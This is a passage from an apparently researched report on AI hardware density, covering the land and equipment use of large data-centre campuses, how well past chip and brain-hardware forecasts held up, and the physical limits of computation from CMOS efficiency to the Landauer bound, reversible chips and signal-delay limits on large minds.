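| Abilene | 1.2 GW | 370,000 m² | About 4 km² | 9% |
| Hyperion | 2 GW | 370,000 m² | 9.1 km² | 4% |
| Fairwater | Not stated | 110,000 m² | 1.3 km² | 9% |

These are the companies' own figures from the planning stage, and all three sites could change as they expand. They are still good enough to compare with the racks because the differences between levels are so large.

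| Area counted | Power per square metre |
|---|---|
| Base of a Rubin rack | 315 kW |
| 40-rack system with aisles | At least 63 kW |
| Floor of Hyperion's buildings | 5.4 kW |
| Floor of Abilene's buildings | 3.2 kW |
| All the land at Abilene | 0.3 kW |
| All the land at Hyperion | 0.2 kW |

Power density is about a thousand times lower across the whole site than over a rack's footprint. Hyperion would use about as much power as the sunlight falling on its land provides, averaged over day and night.

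### What takes up the rest

Crusoe designed each building at Abilene for up to 50,000 Blackwell processors, or about 700 racks. A Blackwell rack measures 600 by 1,068 millimetres, according to HPE, a server maker. The racks for all eight buildings would cover about 3,600 square metres, which is 1 per cent of the floor area and less than a thousandth of the land. If Abilene has the same ratio of supporting racks to computing racks as NVIDIA's 40-rack system, and its aisles take up as much space as its racks, the racks and aisles together would cover about 18,000 square metres, or 5 per cent of the floor area.

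Much of the remaining floor holds switchgear, batteries, pumps, pipes, corridors, loading areas and offices. The halls are probably also roomier than this estimate assumes. Technicians need room to bring in racks weighing almost two tonnes, and an owner who expects to replace the equipment every few years has reason to leave space for a different layout.

High-voltage lines end at an outdoor substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and transformers beside the buildings lower it again. A substation for a gigawatt can cover several hectares because its bare conductors need metres of clear air around them. Large transformers also contain flammable oil, so engineers place them well apart or build fire walls between them.

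Backup generators take up several times as much ground as the computing racks. A large diesel generator produces about 3 megawatts and fits in a 12-metre container. Backing up a gigawatt would take about 330 of them, which would cover 10,000 square metres, or 20,000 with room for access. Some owners save space by backing up only part of the load, since a training run can restart from its last saved state.

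The heat also has to leave the site, almost always into the air. A cubic metre of air absorbs about 12 kilojoules as it warms by 10 degrees, so removing a gigawatt of heat takes 83,000 cubic metres of air every second. If fans move the air at 3 metres a second, their openings must add up to 28,000 square metres, twelve times the area under the 3,200 Rubin racks that produce most of the heat. The coolers also need gaps between them, or they would draw in one another's hot exhaust. Evaporating water would reduce the airflow and the fan area required. Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet across, along the sides of its buildings.

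| Equipment for one gigawatt | Approximate area |
|---|---|
| Rubin racks | 2,300 m² |
| All racks, with aisles | 11,500 m² |
| Diesel generators, with access | 20,000 m² |
| Fan openings | 28,000 m² |
| Substation | 30,000–50,000 m² |

These items take up about a tenth of a square kilometre, while Abilene has 3.4 square kilometres of land per gigawatt. Even if pipes, transformers, gaps between coolers and everything else tripled the total, it would still be less than a tenth of the land. Roads, rainwater ponds, construction yards, distance from neighbours and room for more buildings take up much of the rest. Some sites also have their own power plants. Abilene has gas turbines, and the utility Entergy planned three gas-fired plants with about 2.3 gigawatts of capacity to serve Hyperion, two of them near the campus.

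Rural land costs little compared with the hardware, so developers have had little reason to economise on it. They could build on much less land, for example by stacking floors. Microsoft already uses two storeys at Fairwater, partly to shorten the cables between racks.

### What denser chips could save

If new chips did ten times as much arithmetic per litre but used the same energy per operation, the racks for a given job would shrink by 90 per cent, but the site would still need the same substation, generators and fans. If the aisles and supporting racks shrank in proportion, Abilene's buildings could lose about 4 per cent of their floor area, or less than half a per cent of the site. Packing the halls more tightly could save more, but even removing all eight buildings would free only 9 per cent of the site.

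Reducing the energy per operation would save far more space. If chips needed half the energy for the same work, the site could run with about half the generators, coolers and transformers, even if the chips were no smaller.

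## How well have past forecasts of hardware density held up?

The energy used per operation also explains one of the chip industry's worst forecasts. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was a joint forecast by chipmakers and researchers. Its *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) predicted that processors would run at 53 gigahertz in 2018, but the fastest desktop processors that year reached about 5. Yet the previous edition, ITRS (2001), had predicted transistor density 15 years ahead to within 15 per cent.

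| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components on a chip (Gordon Moore) | 1965 | 65,000 by 1975 | About 32,000 |
| Components on a chip (Gordon Moore) | 1975 | Doubling every two years from about 1980 | Every 2.1 years per die up to 2026 |
| Transistor density (industry roadmap) | 2001 | 29 million/mm² in 2016 | 25–26 million/mm² in large and small processors |
| Clock speed (industry roadmap) | 2001 | 11.5 GHz in 2010, 28.8 GHz in 2016 | Under 4 GHz, then about 5 GHz |
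| Clock speed (industry roadmap) | 2003 | 53.2 GHz in 2018 | About 5 GHz |
| SRAM density (industry roadmap) | 2003 | 19 Mb/mm² in 2018 | 25 Mb/mm² |
| DRAM density (industry roadmap) | 2003 | 0.40 Gb/mm² in 2018 | 0.32 in 2021, up to 0.59 in 2026 |
| Logic density (industry roadmap) | 2020 | 1.7 times by 2025 | 1.7 times (TSMC's N5 to N2) |
| Flash memory (Kioxia) | 2024 | 1,000 layers and 100 Gb/mm² by 2027 | 332 layers and 37.6 Gb/mm² in 2026 |
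| Brain-equivalent speed for $1,000 (Hans Moravec) | 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second by 2030 | 2017 |
| Brain-equivalent cheap machines (Hans Moravec) | 1998 | 10¹⁴ operations per second and 100 terabytes in the 2020s | Speed by 2025, memory still far too expensive |
| Brain-equivalent speed for $1,000 (Ray Kurzweil) | 1999 | 2×10¹⁶ operations per second by about 2020 | 40 to 340 times less |

### Density and clock speed

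The roadmaps measure shrinking by the half-pitch, which is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires. In 2003 the ITRS forecast a half-pitch of 21 nanometres for processors in 2018, falling by about 11 per cent a year. Its successor, IRDS (2020), gives 18 nanometres for processors in 2020, less than a year behind that schedule. SRAM density did better than expected, reaching 25 megabits per square millimetre, according to SemiWiki, in the 7-nanometre generation that entered production in 2018.

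Forecasts of clock speed were accurate only in the short term. Design & Reuse reported that chipmakers were reaching 2.1 gigahertz in 2001, as the 1999 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) had predicted. The ITRS then raised its forecast for 2010 from 11.5 gigahertz in the 2001 edition to 15.1 in the 2003 edition, shortly before clock speeds levelled off.

The 2003 roadmap also limited a large processor to 300 watts in 2018, which was realistic. But at 300 watts, a processor with 14 billion transistors running at 53 gigahertz could use only 4×10⁻¹⁹ joules per transistor per clock cycle. NVIDIA's H100, introduced in 2022, uses about 12 times as much. According to the IRDS, circuits could have run at tens of gigahertz if heat had not limited them.

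Later roadmaps were more cautious about speed. IRDS's *More Moore* (2016) projected a 22 per cent improvement in performance per generation up to 2030. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) reduced this to 6 per cent until 2025 and projected a slight decline on average over the period to 2034. The 2020 projection now looks too pessimistic. TSMC's *Transistor Structure* reports a 15 per cent gain in speed or a 30 per cent cut in power for N2, whereas the IRDS had expected the energy per switch to fall by only 11 per cent per generation. TSMC and the IRDS measure speed differently, however.

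Its density forecast was almost exactly right. It predicted growth of 1.3 times per generation, or 1.69 times over the two generations from 2020 to 2025. Between TSMC's N5 and N2 processes, the height of the smallest standard cells fell from 210 to about 130 nanometres and the gate pitch fell from 51 to 48 nanometres, making the cells about 1.7 times denser.

### Changing what counts

Moore forecast the number of components on a chip, which can grow without any gain in density if chips get larger. In 1975 he attributed past growth to larger chips, smaller features and cleverer layouts, and he lowered the growth rate he forecast because he saw little room left to improve layouts.

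Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 had 29,000 transistors on 33 square millimetres of silicon. A Rubin processor has 336 billion on two dies with a total area of about 1,600 square millimetres. The number of transistors per processor doubled every 2.0 years, which is Moore's rate, but the number per square millimetre doubled only every 2.7 years. Most of the difference came from larger dies, and the rest came from using two dies instead of one.

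Chipmakers shifted from raising clock speeds to adding processor cores. The IRDS assumes that total throughput will grow by a factor of 1.7 per generation and derives the number of cores from that assumption. Throughput would rise 14-fold by 2034 if engineers solve the heat problem, but only 3.8-fold if they don't.

Process node names also made chip features seem to shrink faster than they did. EDACafe (2020) cites a complaint in the IRDS that the "5-nanometre" generation would be the 18-nanometre node under the original definition.

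### How long dates slip

| Technology | Expected | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 2-nanometre generation | 2024 | Late 2025 | About 1 year |
| CFETs (stacked transistors) | 2028 | Now expected in the early 2030s | 2–5 years |
| Flash with 1,000 layers | 2027 | Samsung aims for about 2030 | About 3 years |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | After 2007 | 2019 | About 10 years |
| DRAM with 4F² cells | 2011 | First product expected at the end of 2026 | About 15 years |
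| 450-millimetre wafers | 2013 | Chipmakers gave up | Never arrived |

A new process generation usually arrives about a year late, and the reported delay to NVIDIA's Kyber rack is only slightly longer. Chip dimensions can also turn out larger than forecast. SemiWiki expected TSMC's 2-nanometre generation to have a gate pitch of 40 to 44 nanometres and a wire pitch of 18 to 21. The actual pitches are about 48 and 22, so the area they imply is 14 to 47 per cent larger than expected.

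New kinds of equipment and memory cell take much longer. Extreme ultraviolet lithography prints finer patterns by using light of a shorter wavelength. A company set up to develop it began investing in 1997, and mass production followed in 2019, according to the IRDS. The 450-millimetre wafer was meant to make chips cheaper. The ITRS moved its forecast date for the wafer from 2013 to 2012, and then, according to Allan (2010), to 2014–2016. Chipmakers abandoned the plan because the savings didn't justify re-equipping their factories.

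The planners were better at predicting which technologies would arrive than when they would arrive. In 1998 the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) described three major changes to the transistor, including the fin-shaped channels that preceded nanosheets. All three reached production between 2003 and 2011.

### Dates for a cheap artificial brain

Forecasts of affordable brain-equivalent hardware depend on chip density and on two other uncertain quantities, the price of chips and the amount of computation a brain performs. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2030. NVIDIA's GTX 1080 Ti graphics card reached that speed in 2017 for $699.

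Moravec raised his estimate of the processing speed needed to match the human brain to 10¹⁴ operations per second in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He estimated that 100 terabytes of memory would also be needed and expected cheap machines to provide both in the 2020s, assuming that memory would keep pace with processing. A $2,000 graphics card reached that speed in 2025, but it has only 32 gigabytes of memory, and 100 terabytes of DRAM would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

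In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2×10¹⁶ operations per second by about 2020. Adjusted for inflation, that sum would have bought two NVIDIA RTX 3080 cards in 2020, which together could do 6×10¹³ operations per second with 32-bit numbers or 5×10¹⁴ with 8-bit numbers. Kurzweil had assumed that computing power per dollar would double every year, but it grew more slowly.

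The two men's targets differ by a factor of up to 2,000, so their dates depend as much on their estimates of the brain as on their forecasts of hardware.

### The case for headroom in 2021

By 2021 many people in the chip industry thought that shrinking was nearly over, although transistor density had doubled about every two and a half years for half a century despite repeated predictions that it would stop. Even the IRDS, which projected that shrinking would end around 2028, seemed to imply a density of about a billion transistors per square millimetre by then, roughly 20 times that of NVIDIA's chips in 2021.

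Stacking was expected to increase density much more. A block 3 centimetres square and 4 millimetres thick could hold 100 layers of logic with 100 trillion transistors. It would still contain about 2 billion silicon atoms per transistor, whereas DNA stores a bit in a few dozen atoms. New kinds of memory could replace DRAM, and liquid flowing through channels could remove the heat. Customers could also buy more silicon, and $10 billion might pay for a computer made of 100,000 wafers.

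Five years later, density has fallen behind the trend of doubling every two and a half years. NVIDIA's A100 processor of 2020 had 66 million transistors per square millimetre. Rubin has 210 million, which is 3.2 times as many, but the trend would have given 5.3 times. A density of one billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028 is out of reach. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites an estimate of 313 million for the densest logic in TSMC's N2 process, and the gain planned for TSMC's later A14 process would raise that to about 385 million.

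Stacking has worked for flash and DRAM but hardly at all for fast logic. At Rubin's power per transistor, the block with 100 layers would produce about 600 kilowatts. It would match a Rubin die's power per cubic centimetre only if each transistor used about a hundredth as much power. Heat flux has nearly tripled, from about 48 watts per square centimetre in the A100 to at least 134 in Rubin, although some optimists expected further shrinking to keep it from rising much.

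No new memory has replaced DRAM, and Intel gave up its main candidate, 3D XPoint, in 2022. SRAM density rose by only about a fifth between N5 and N2, according to Lammers. SemiAnalysis calculated that one version of TSMC's 3-nanometre generation reduced the cost per transistor by only about 15 per cent, the smallest improvement for a major process in more than 50 years.

Customers did buy more silicon. The 400,000 Blackwell processors planned for Abilene contain about 640 square metres of it, the area of roughly 9,000 whole wafers. Each processor also became much faster, with Rubin doing 13 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as the A100. Higher density contributed a factor of 3.2, larger area 1.9 and better design 2.1. The optimists were right that there was plenty of room for improvement, but they expected too much of it to come from density.

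### Trends, predicted limits and 2035

Predictions that chip components would stop shrinking have usually been too early. According to the IRDS, the 2013 roadmap projected that shrinking in two dimensions would reach fundamental limits between 2015 and 2021. The 2020 edition moved the date to about 2028, and imec now expects cells to keep getting shorter until at least 2038. But the forecasters were right about the obstacles. TSMC's current plans would double density in about 11 years, four times the average doubling time since 1978.

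Simple extrapolation can fail within a few years. According to Blocks and Files' *Kioxia plots tech route to 1,000 layer 3D NAND by 2027* (2024), Kioxia based its forecast on the number of layers in flash, which had grown by 33 per cent a year up to 2022. Five more years at that rate would bring it from 238 to about 1,000. Kioxia's 332 layers in 2026 represent growth of only 9 per cent a year since 2022, and Samsung's 430 represent 16 per cent.

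Kioxia told Blocks and Files that its forecast described what was technically possible, not a product plan. Its manufacturing partner, Western Digital, was already declaring the "end of the layers race" because each increase in layer count required more investment and saved less money. Western Digital's reasoning about costs proved more accurate than extrapolating the trend. The IRDS underestimated progress in 2020, when it described 192 and 256 layers as merely possible.

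The most accurate of these forecasts looked only five years ahead and assumed slower growth than in the past. At TSMC's present pace of 6 per cent a year, transistor density in 2035 would be 1.8 times that of N2, and at imec's 10 per cent it would be 2.6 times. Most past density forecasts missed by less than a factor of three, so a reasonable range for 2035 is just over 1 to about 6 times N2's density. Doubling every two and a half years would give 16 times, which now looks very unlikely.

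Forecasts of quantities that depend on heat or price, such as operations per second per litre or per dollar, need a margin of at least a factor of ten, and the largest errors so far have been optimistic. Any forecast that relies on a new kind of transistor or memory should also allow for the technology arriving 3 to 15 years late or never reaching the market.

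## What do the laws of physics allow beyond today's chips?

Even a sixfold gain in density by 2035 would leave chips far from the limits of physics. Ordinary silicon processors might eventually do between ten and a few hundred times as much arithmetic per joule as Rubin. A machine that erased bits with the least possible heat could do millions of times as much, and one that avoided erasing them could in principle do even more.

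### How efficient can ordinary silicon become?

The energy of each operation largely determines how closely engineers can pack processors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how low that energy could go in CMOS, the transistor technology behind nearly all present chips. They added the energy lost in switching transistors to the energy lost in charging wires:

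energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat from switching one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch per operation. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of wire per transistor, and V is the voltage. Nobody knows the best achievable values, so the model uses a range for each.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch (Q) | 0.03–1 attojoules (10⁻¹⁸ J) | Earlier estimates for reliable switching |
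| Switches per 4-bit operation (N) | 30–3,000 | From a bare multiplier to one with control circuits |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 20–200 picofarads per metre | Today's value is the upper end |
| Wire per transistor (L) | 12.5–190 nanometres | Five times the gate pitch |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1–0.6 volts | The industry's forecast is the upper end |

The lowest count of switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at each step. Real chips have far more circuitry. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800.

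In the middle of these ranges, switching and wiring each take roughly 50 attojoules per operation. Sampling the ranges at random gave a central estimate of 4.7×10¹⁵ FLOP/J at 4 bits, with a standard deviation of a factor of five. The model assumes that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so the 16-bit limit is 2.9×10¹⁴ FLOP/J, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. In a summary for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency could still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

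Rubin has used up little of this room for improvement. If the processor draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, it does about 2×10¹² FLOP/J at 16 bits, which leaves room for a 130- to 170-fold improvement. At 4 bits it does 1.5 to 1.9×10¹³ FLOP/J, which leaves room for a 240- to 310-fold improvement. More room remains at 4 bits because Rubin runs only about 9 times faster at 4 bits than at 16, while the model assumes that a perfect chip would gain a factor of 16.

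The model leaves out leakage because Ho and colleagues calculated that 80 billion modern transistors would leak only about 10 milliwatts. That estimate seems too optimistic. Mo and colleagues allowed a tenth of rated power for constant losses, which would be about 200 watts in Rubin. Very low voltages also require transistors that leak more, and some of the research behind the model puts the most efficient voltage at about 0.2 volts, twice the lowest voltage in the model's range.

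The model also leaves out the energy needed to read from main memory. Reading a 4-bit parameter from HBM takes about 12 picojoules today, more than 50,000 times the energy of an operation at the central limit. A language model serving one user would therefore gain almost nothing from more efficient arithmetic alone.

Where arithmetic does dominate, as in training, chips would use the gain mostly to stack more layers of transistors. At Rubin's heat flux, a square centimetre of silicon at the central limit could do 6×10¹⁷ operations per second, the same as 18 Rubin processors. One layer of transistors at today's density and clock speed could do about a fiftieth of that, so the chip would need about 50 layers.

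### Why Michael Frank expects less

Frank and Edwards estimate that conventional CMOS is within about a factor of ten of its limit. They expect the industry's roadmap to bring a twofold improvement, and perhaps a further fourfold improvement to be possible before random thermal motion begins to disturb the signals.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Frank and Edwards measure the energy of switching one logic node, meaning a gate's output together with the wires and inputs it drives. Ho and colleagues measure the energy of a whole arithmetic operation, which also falls when designers find ways to do it with fewer switching events. Such improvements have mattered as much as better transistors. Frontier, the leading supercomputer of 2022, was about 41,600 times as energy-efficient as ASCI Red, the leading supercomputer of 1997. Frank and Edwards attribute a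 factor of 200 to devices and 208 to architecture. If each could contribute another factor of ten, the total would be 100, which is within Epoch's range.

The two estimates also differ on the energy of the switch itself. Both give roughly a tenth of an attojoule or a little more for the channel of a single transistor. But Frank and Edwards point out that wires, stray capacitance and the other gates on the same output multiply the energy of a real node by 30 to 40. They calculate that switching a node at 0.245 volts would still take 40 attojoules. A transistor and its wire take 0.36 attojoules at the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges. Even a node with ten such transistors would use less than a tenth of Frank and Edwards' figure.

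Frank has worked on reversible computing, the main alternative to conventional chips, since the 1990s and now works for a company that develops it, so he stands to gain if conventional chips are close to their limits. But he bases his numbers on the industry's own roadmap, and recent progress fits them fairly well. IBM's new stacked transistors are up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than the 2-nanometre chip it showed in 2021, as Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, and they may take five years to reach the market. A tenfold improvement over Rubin looks plausible if designers also improve the architecture, but an improvement of several hundred times would need transistors and wires much smaller than any on the roadmap.

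### The least heat for erasing a bit

The Landauer limit applies to any technology that erases information. Rolf Landauer of IBM derived it in 1961 from the rule that total entropy can't fall. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, retrace the argument. The data in a memory device contributes an entropy of

S = −k Σ p ln p,

where p is the probability of each state and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. After erasure it is certainly 0, and its entropy is zero. The surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the bit has lost, and at temperature T this takes heat of

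E ≥ kT ln 2 ≈ 1.38×10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules

at a room temperature of 300 kelvin.

This figure is the minimum for each bit of information lost, though people often quote it as the minimum for every operation. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The other three input pairs all give 0, so you can't tell from a 0 which pair produced it. In Landauer's example, eight equally likely states of the gate merge into four that are not equally likely, which loses about 1.2 bits. Other devices lose much less. DeBenedictis and colleagues calculated a minimum heat of less than a thousandth of kT ln 2 per step for an artificial synapse that rarely receives anything new to learn.

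Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note, uses the limit to estimate the maximum number of operations per joule. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 3×10²⁰ erasures per joule, this gives 3×10¹⁹ FLOP/J. Rubin does slightly less than 10¹³ FLOP/J at 8 bits, so the limit allows efficiency three to four million times higher, or about six and a half orders of magnitude.

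Ten erasures per operation is optimistic, though. A typical 8-bit multiplier has about 300 gates, and most gates erase roughly one bit each time they operate. Reliable signals also need 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, according to Ho and colleagues. Together, these corrections reduce the room for improvement to a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

| Limit | FLOP/J | Compared with Rubin at the same precision |
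|---|---|---|
| CMOS, central estimate, 16 bits | 2.9×10¹⁴ | 130–170 times |
| CMOS, central estimate, 4 bits | 4.7×10¹⁵ | 240–310 times |
| Ordinary gates with reliable signals, 8 bits | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ | 1,000–10,000 times |
| Landauer limit with ten erasures, 8 bits | 3×10¹⁹ | 3–4 million times |

Single memory cells have come close to the Landauer limit in the laboratory. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell that stores a bit as the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor. Flipping the bit takes about five times the limit's energy, according to *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026).

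The device works at −269 °C, where Landauer's limit is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and even a perfect one would raise the total energy about 70-fold, to five times the room-temperature limit for each bit. Real refrigerators use more energy, so cooling a computer can't bring its total energy use below the room-temperature limit.

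### Computing without erasing

A computer that never erased a bit would not be subject to the Landauer limit. The practical reason to build one is that it could also recover the energy in its wires, which is about a million times the Landauer limit.

To write a 1, an ordinary gate connects a wire to a fixed voltage. Half of the energy drawn from the supply turns into heat at once, however slowly the gate works, and the other half does so when the gate connects the wire to ground again. An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually, so that the wire's voltage keeps up with it. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the heat from each change as

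E = (RC/t) × CV²,

where R is the resistance of the path, C is the capacitance of the wire and t is the time the change takes. If t is 100 times RC, the circuit loses a fiftieth of what an ordinary gate loses. The supply then lowers its voltage just as gradually, and the charge flows back to it for the next cycle.

This works only if the charge can flow back. The circuit can open the right path only while it still holds the information that set the wire's value. If a gate has erased that information, all the energy stored on the wire is lost as heat. Adiabatic circuits therefore need reversible logic, in which the outputs always determine the inputs. To clear intermediate results, a reversible machine copies its answer and then runs the calculation backwards.

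The backward run roughly doubles the number of steps, and the machine needs extra memory until that run is finished. Most adiabatic designs carry each signal on a pair of wires, which doubles the number of transistors. The power supply has to deliver several carefully timed voltage waves. Running more slowly saves energy only up to a point, because the transistors leak for longer. Energy loss is lowest at the speed where leakage accounts for half of it. Correcting errors and taking in unpredictable data from outside still erase bits. Thornton doesn't expect general-purpose processors of this kind, but he thinks the method could suit repetitive arithmetic in AI chips.

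AI also suits reversible computing because many processors can share the work (Quanta Magazine, 2025). A reversible chip running at half speed gives off half as much heat per operation, so it uses a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the work of one full-speed chip with half the total power, and designers can pack them closer together.

The same reasoning shows how the speed of a large machine depends on its shape. Suppose a machine of volume V and surface area A is full of reversible processors that run at speed f. It produces heat in proportion to V × f², and its surface can remove heat only in proportion to A. The highest speed is therefore proportional to √(A/V), and the total work per second, V × f, is proportional to √(AV). *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) proves that no machine, classical or quantum, can do better than this, and that the work per second of machines that erase bits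 can grow only in proportion to A. A cube ten times as wide could therefore do about 316 times as much reversible computing per second, but only 100 times as much computing that erases bits.

Frank and Edwards estimate that adiabatic CMOS, a form of reversible computing, could do about 100 times as much switching per joule as the best conventional CMOS, not counting the extra gates that reversible logic needs. This estimate is for dies that use about a hundredth of a watt each. The advantage shrinks as the power rises and would nearly vanish at 100 watts per die. Saving energy this way would therefore take much more silicon. To use 100 watts efficiently, a machine would need about 10,000 of the low-power dies, which would form a stack half a metre high even if each were only 50 micrometres thick.

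### Reversible chips so far

About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked, but DeBenedictis (2026) reports in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* that none became complex enough to be worth selling. He blames the inductors, the coils that store the recovered energy between cycles. Such a chip takes in nearly as much power as an ordinary one and saves energy only because most of that power flows back out. For a processor like Rubin, the coils would have to pass about two kilowatts back and forth with very little loss.

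DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which need extreme cold. He calculates that one layer would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but a processor like NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds.

The most advanced chip so far is probably Ice River, from the London company Vaire Computing, where Frank works. In August 2025 it used around 30 per cent less energy than an ordinary chip for the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank said it was the first to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling supply on the same chip. The saving is only a factor of 1.4, which one or two new generations of ordinary chips would match, although eeNews Europe had suggested that any double-digit saving would be noteworthy. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that the technology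 would take a long time to become mainstream.

### Molecular storage and the sugar-cube computer

Storage has much more room to improve than arithmetic. At one bit per cubic nanometre, a cubic centimetre holds 10²¹ bits, or 125 exabytes. This is about 350 million times the density of an HBM stack and more than a million times that of a flash die 50 micrometres thick. The brain-sized workload's 100 terabytes would fit in a cube less than a tenth of a millimetre wide.

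A cubic nanometre of diamond contains about 176 atoms, so this density leaves some space for the machinery that reads the bits. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, describes a denser scheme by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, in which a hydrogen or fluorine atom at a particular place on a long molecule stands for a 0 or a 1. Drexler estimated that this scheme would use around 10 atoms per bit, including the reading devices, compared with 32 for DNA, not counting reading equipment.

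Reading molecular memory needn't take much energy. If reading a bit took 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly the energy scale of a chemical bond, reading the brain-sized workload's 10¹⁵ bytes per second would release less than a milliwatt of heat. The hard part would be building a reader for every small group of molecules and connecting all the readers.

Drexler also designed a computer on this scale. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he described logic gates made of molecular rods that slide and block one another, and calculated that a machine the size of a sugar cube could carry out 10²¹ instructions per second. That volume excludes the power supply and cooling. At his estimate of 10¹⁶ instructions per joule, the cube would give off 100 kilowatts, about 60 times as much per cubic centimetre as a Rubin die. If water channels filled half the cube and the water warmed by 10 degrees, it would have to flow at nearly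 50 metres per second to remove this heat.

The cube and its equipment could probably still fit in a single cabinet, since a Rubin rack already handles twice as much power. The cube would carry out about 800 times as many instructions per second as the rack does 8-bit operations. A known kind of matter might therefore support such density, but nobody has made even one of Drexler's gates, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that no tool could place atoms as precisely as the design requires.

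### Limits that engineers can ignore

Three better-known limits are much higher, because they treat all of a computer's mass as usable energy. In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann divided the energy of a mass, mc², by Planck's constant. This gave a maximum of 1.4×10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. Jacob Bekenstein, a physicist, derived a limit on storage in a sphere, which Sandberg writes as

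bits ≤ 2.6×10⁴³ × mass in kilograms × radius in metres.

By this formula, a single proton could hold 44 bits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that one kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume could perform 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second and store 2×10³¹ bits.

| Kind of storage | Bits per cubic centimetre |
|---|---|
| HBM stack | 3×10¹² |
| Flash die 50 micrometres thick | 8×10¹⁴ |
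| One bit per cubic nanometre | 10²¹ |
| Drexler's molecules | 5×10²¹ |
| Lloyd's one-litre computer | 2×10²⁸ |
| Bekenstein bound for one kilogram in a litre | 2×10³⁹ |

Lloyd's computer is a kilogram of matter turned entirely into radiation. It would hold as much energy as a 21-megatonne bomb releases, and its temperature would be hundreds of millions of degrees. No material could contain it. The Bekenstein bound is even further from practical use, because it counts quantum states that nobody knows how to write or read. Sandberg quotes Landauer's objection to physicists publishing such limits from napkin calculations.

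Ordinary matter fails much earlier, because above about 10¹⁵ changes of state per second, each change involves more energy than a chemical bond can withstand. Heat becomes a problem even sooner. Sandberg considers a block that stores only 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre, fewer than HBM, and erases every bit 10¹⁵ times a second. Even at the Landauer limit, it would give off 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise.

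### How large can one mind be?

The speed of light limits size in another way, because a machine can act as a single unit only as fast as signals can cross it. Sandberg measures this with a ratio:

S = length ÷ (signal speed × time per step).

A signal travelling at 100 metres per second crosses the brain, about 0.1 metres, in about a millisecond. A neuron's cycle also takes about a millisecond, so S is about 1. The parts of a machine with a much higher S would spend most of their time waiting for signals from one another. At the H100's clock speed, light travels only 16 centimetres per cycle, and signals in wires are slower.

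The brain as a whole takes at least a tenth of a second to respond. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in that time, so Sandberg concludes that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be spread over more than twice the width of the Earth. A faster mind would have to be smaller because signals would have less time to cross it.

| Speed compared with a human | Time for one response | Greatest width |
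|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 times | 0.1 milliseconds | 30 km |
| 1 million times | 0.1 microseconds | 30 metres |
| 1 billion times | 0.1 nanoseconds | 3 centimetres |

At these widths, a signal can cross only once per response. If every part had to exchange signals with every other part at each one-millisecond step, the widths would be a hundred times smaller. The brain avoids the need for such constant exchange by doing most of its fast work in local circuits, and Sandberg suggests that much larger minds could do the same.

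Signal delay also limits how far apart a language model's processors can be. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and its processors have to exchange data twice per layer. At 20 tokens a second, each exchange can take up to 250 microseconds, enough time for light to travel 50 kilometres through optical fibre. If delay were the only constraint, the hardware could be spread across a city. At 1,000 tokens a second, the distance falls to one kilometre, less than the width of the Abilene site.

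Compactness therefore matters mainly for speed. At the Rubin rack's density, reading the memory for the brain-sized workload takes 1,200 litres of hardware. Running the workload a million times faster would take a million times as much hardware, which would fill a cube more than 100 metres wide. A machine that large could not act as one mind at that speed. The memory reads alone would use 24 gigawatts. Reversible computing would reduce the heat, but it would require slower processors and more of them, which would make the machine even larger.

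## How much hardware would one human-level mind need?

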